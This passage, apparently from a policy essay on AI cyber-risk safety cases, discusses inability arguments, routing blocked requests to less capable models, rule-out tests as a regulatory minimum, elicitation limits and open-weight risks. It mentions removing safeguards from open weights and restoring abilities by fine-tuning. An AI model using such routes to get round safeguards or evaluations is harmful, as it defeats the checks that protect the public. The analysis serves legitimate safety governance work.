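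Fable's design, which passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, may also depend on that less capable model being unable to do the blocked work. If Opus 4.8 were able and willing to do it, passing on the requests would protect nobody. In June, Anthropic described Opus 4.8 as its next most capable model. By November, the company had newer Opus models and sent blocked biology requests to Opus 5, but it still sent blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8. It may have wanted a model with less hacking ability for those requests. But Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards, so the design doesn't necessarily rely on inability.

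Developers need to test each version of a model separately for each risk, because they can't assume that the less capable model in a family is safe. GPT-6.2 Sol fell below the self-improvement threshold that GPT-6.2 Astra reached, but both met the Critical threshold for cyber.

A public version with safeguards, such as Fable, still has the dangerous ability. To make an inability argument again, the developer would have to change what the model can do, for example by removing relevant material from its training data. Barrett and colleagues suggest that one response to a defeater is to reduce the system's ability and then collect new evidence. That evidence should include attempts to restore the ability through fine-tuning, because an attacker with the weights would try the same thing.

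### Rule-out tests as a minimum requirement

Regulators could require every developer to rule out dangerous cyber capability before releasing a model. This would put the burden on the organisation that knows most about the model and can best afford to test it. It would also reward good elicitation, because a developer could no longer treat a weak test as reassurance. For models far below the threshold, short runs on very easy tasks would be enough to meet the requirement.

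The most serious practical objection to strictly requiring an inability case is that leading models would fail. OpenAI and Anthropic released models in 2026 that they knew were capable, and a strict requirement would have forbidden this however good the safeguards were. It could also have delayed defensive work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that Mozilla classified all 81 flaws as high severity and has fixed many of them. But defenders did not need a public release for this, because OpenAI found the flaws itself and offers the model only to approved customers.

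Testers may also be unable to provide the proof the rule demands. A rule-out is a claim about the upper limit of a model's capabilities, but Engadget reports that AISI described its results for the Astra models as evidence of their minimum capabilities, not their upper limits. If a government institute won't state an upper limit after months of work on a single range, a company's own tests probably shouldn't count as proof of one. A legal requirement could then produce the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave criticised, with developers choosing tests that their models were sure to fail.

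A better rule would let developers of hosted models either rule out the capability to a stated standard or apply the safeguards that a capable model would need. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra in August, though it chose the standard itself and could have changed it. A regulator would have to set the standard and give outside testers access to a version without cyber safeguards, like the one the AI Security Institute used for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The developer would have a reason to test thoroughly, because only good evidence of inability would exempt it from the safeguards.

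Developers of open-weight models don't have the same choice, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. For them, a reasonable minimum is a rule-out test with a large margin to allow for later tools. This would prevent the open release of some useful models, including some that would have turned out to be harmless. That loss is easier to accept for the most capable models, because a mistake with them would do the most damage and the developer could still offer hosted access while gathering more evidence.
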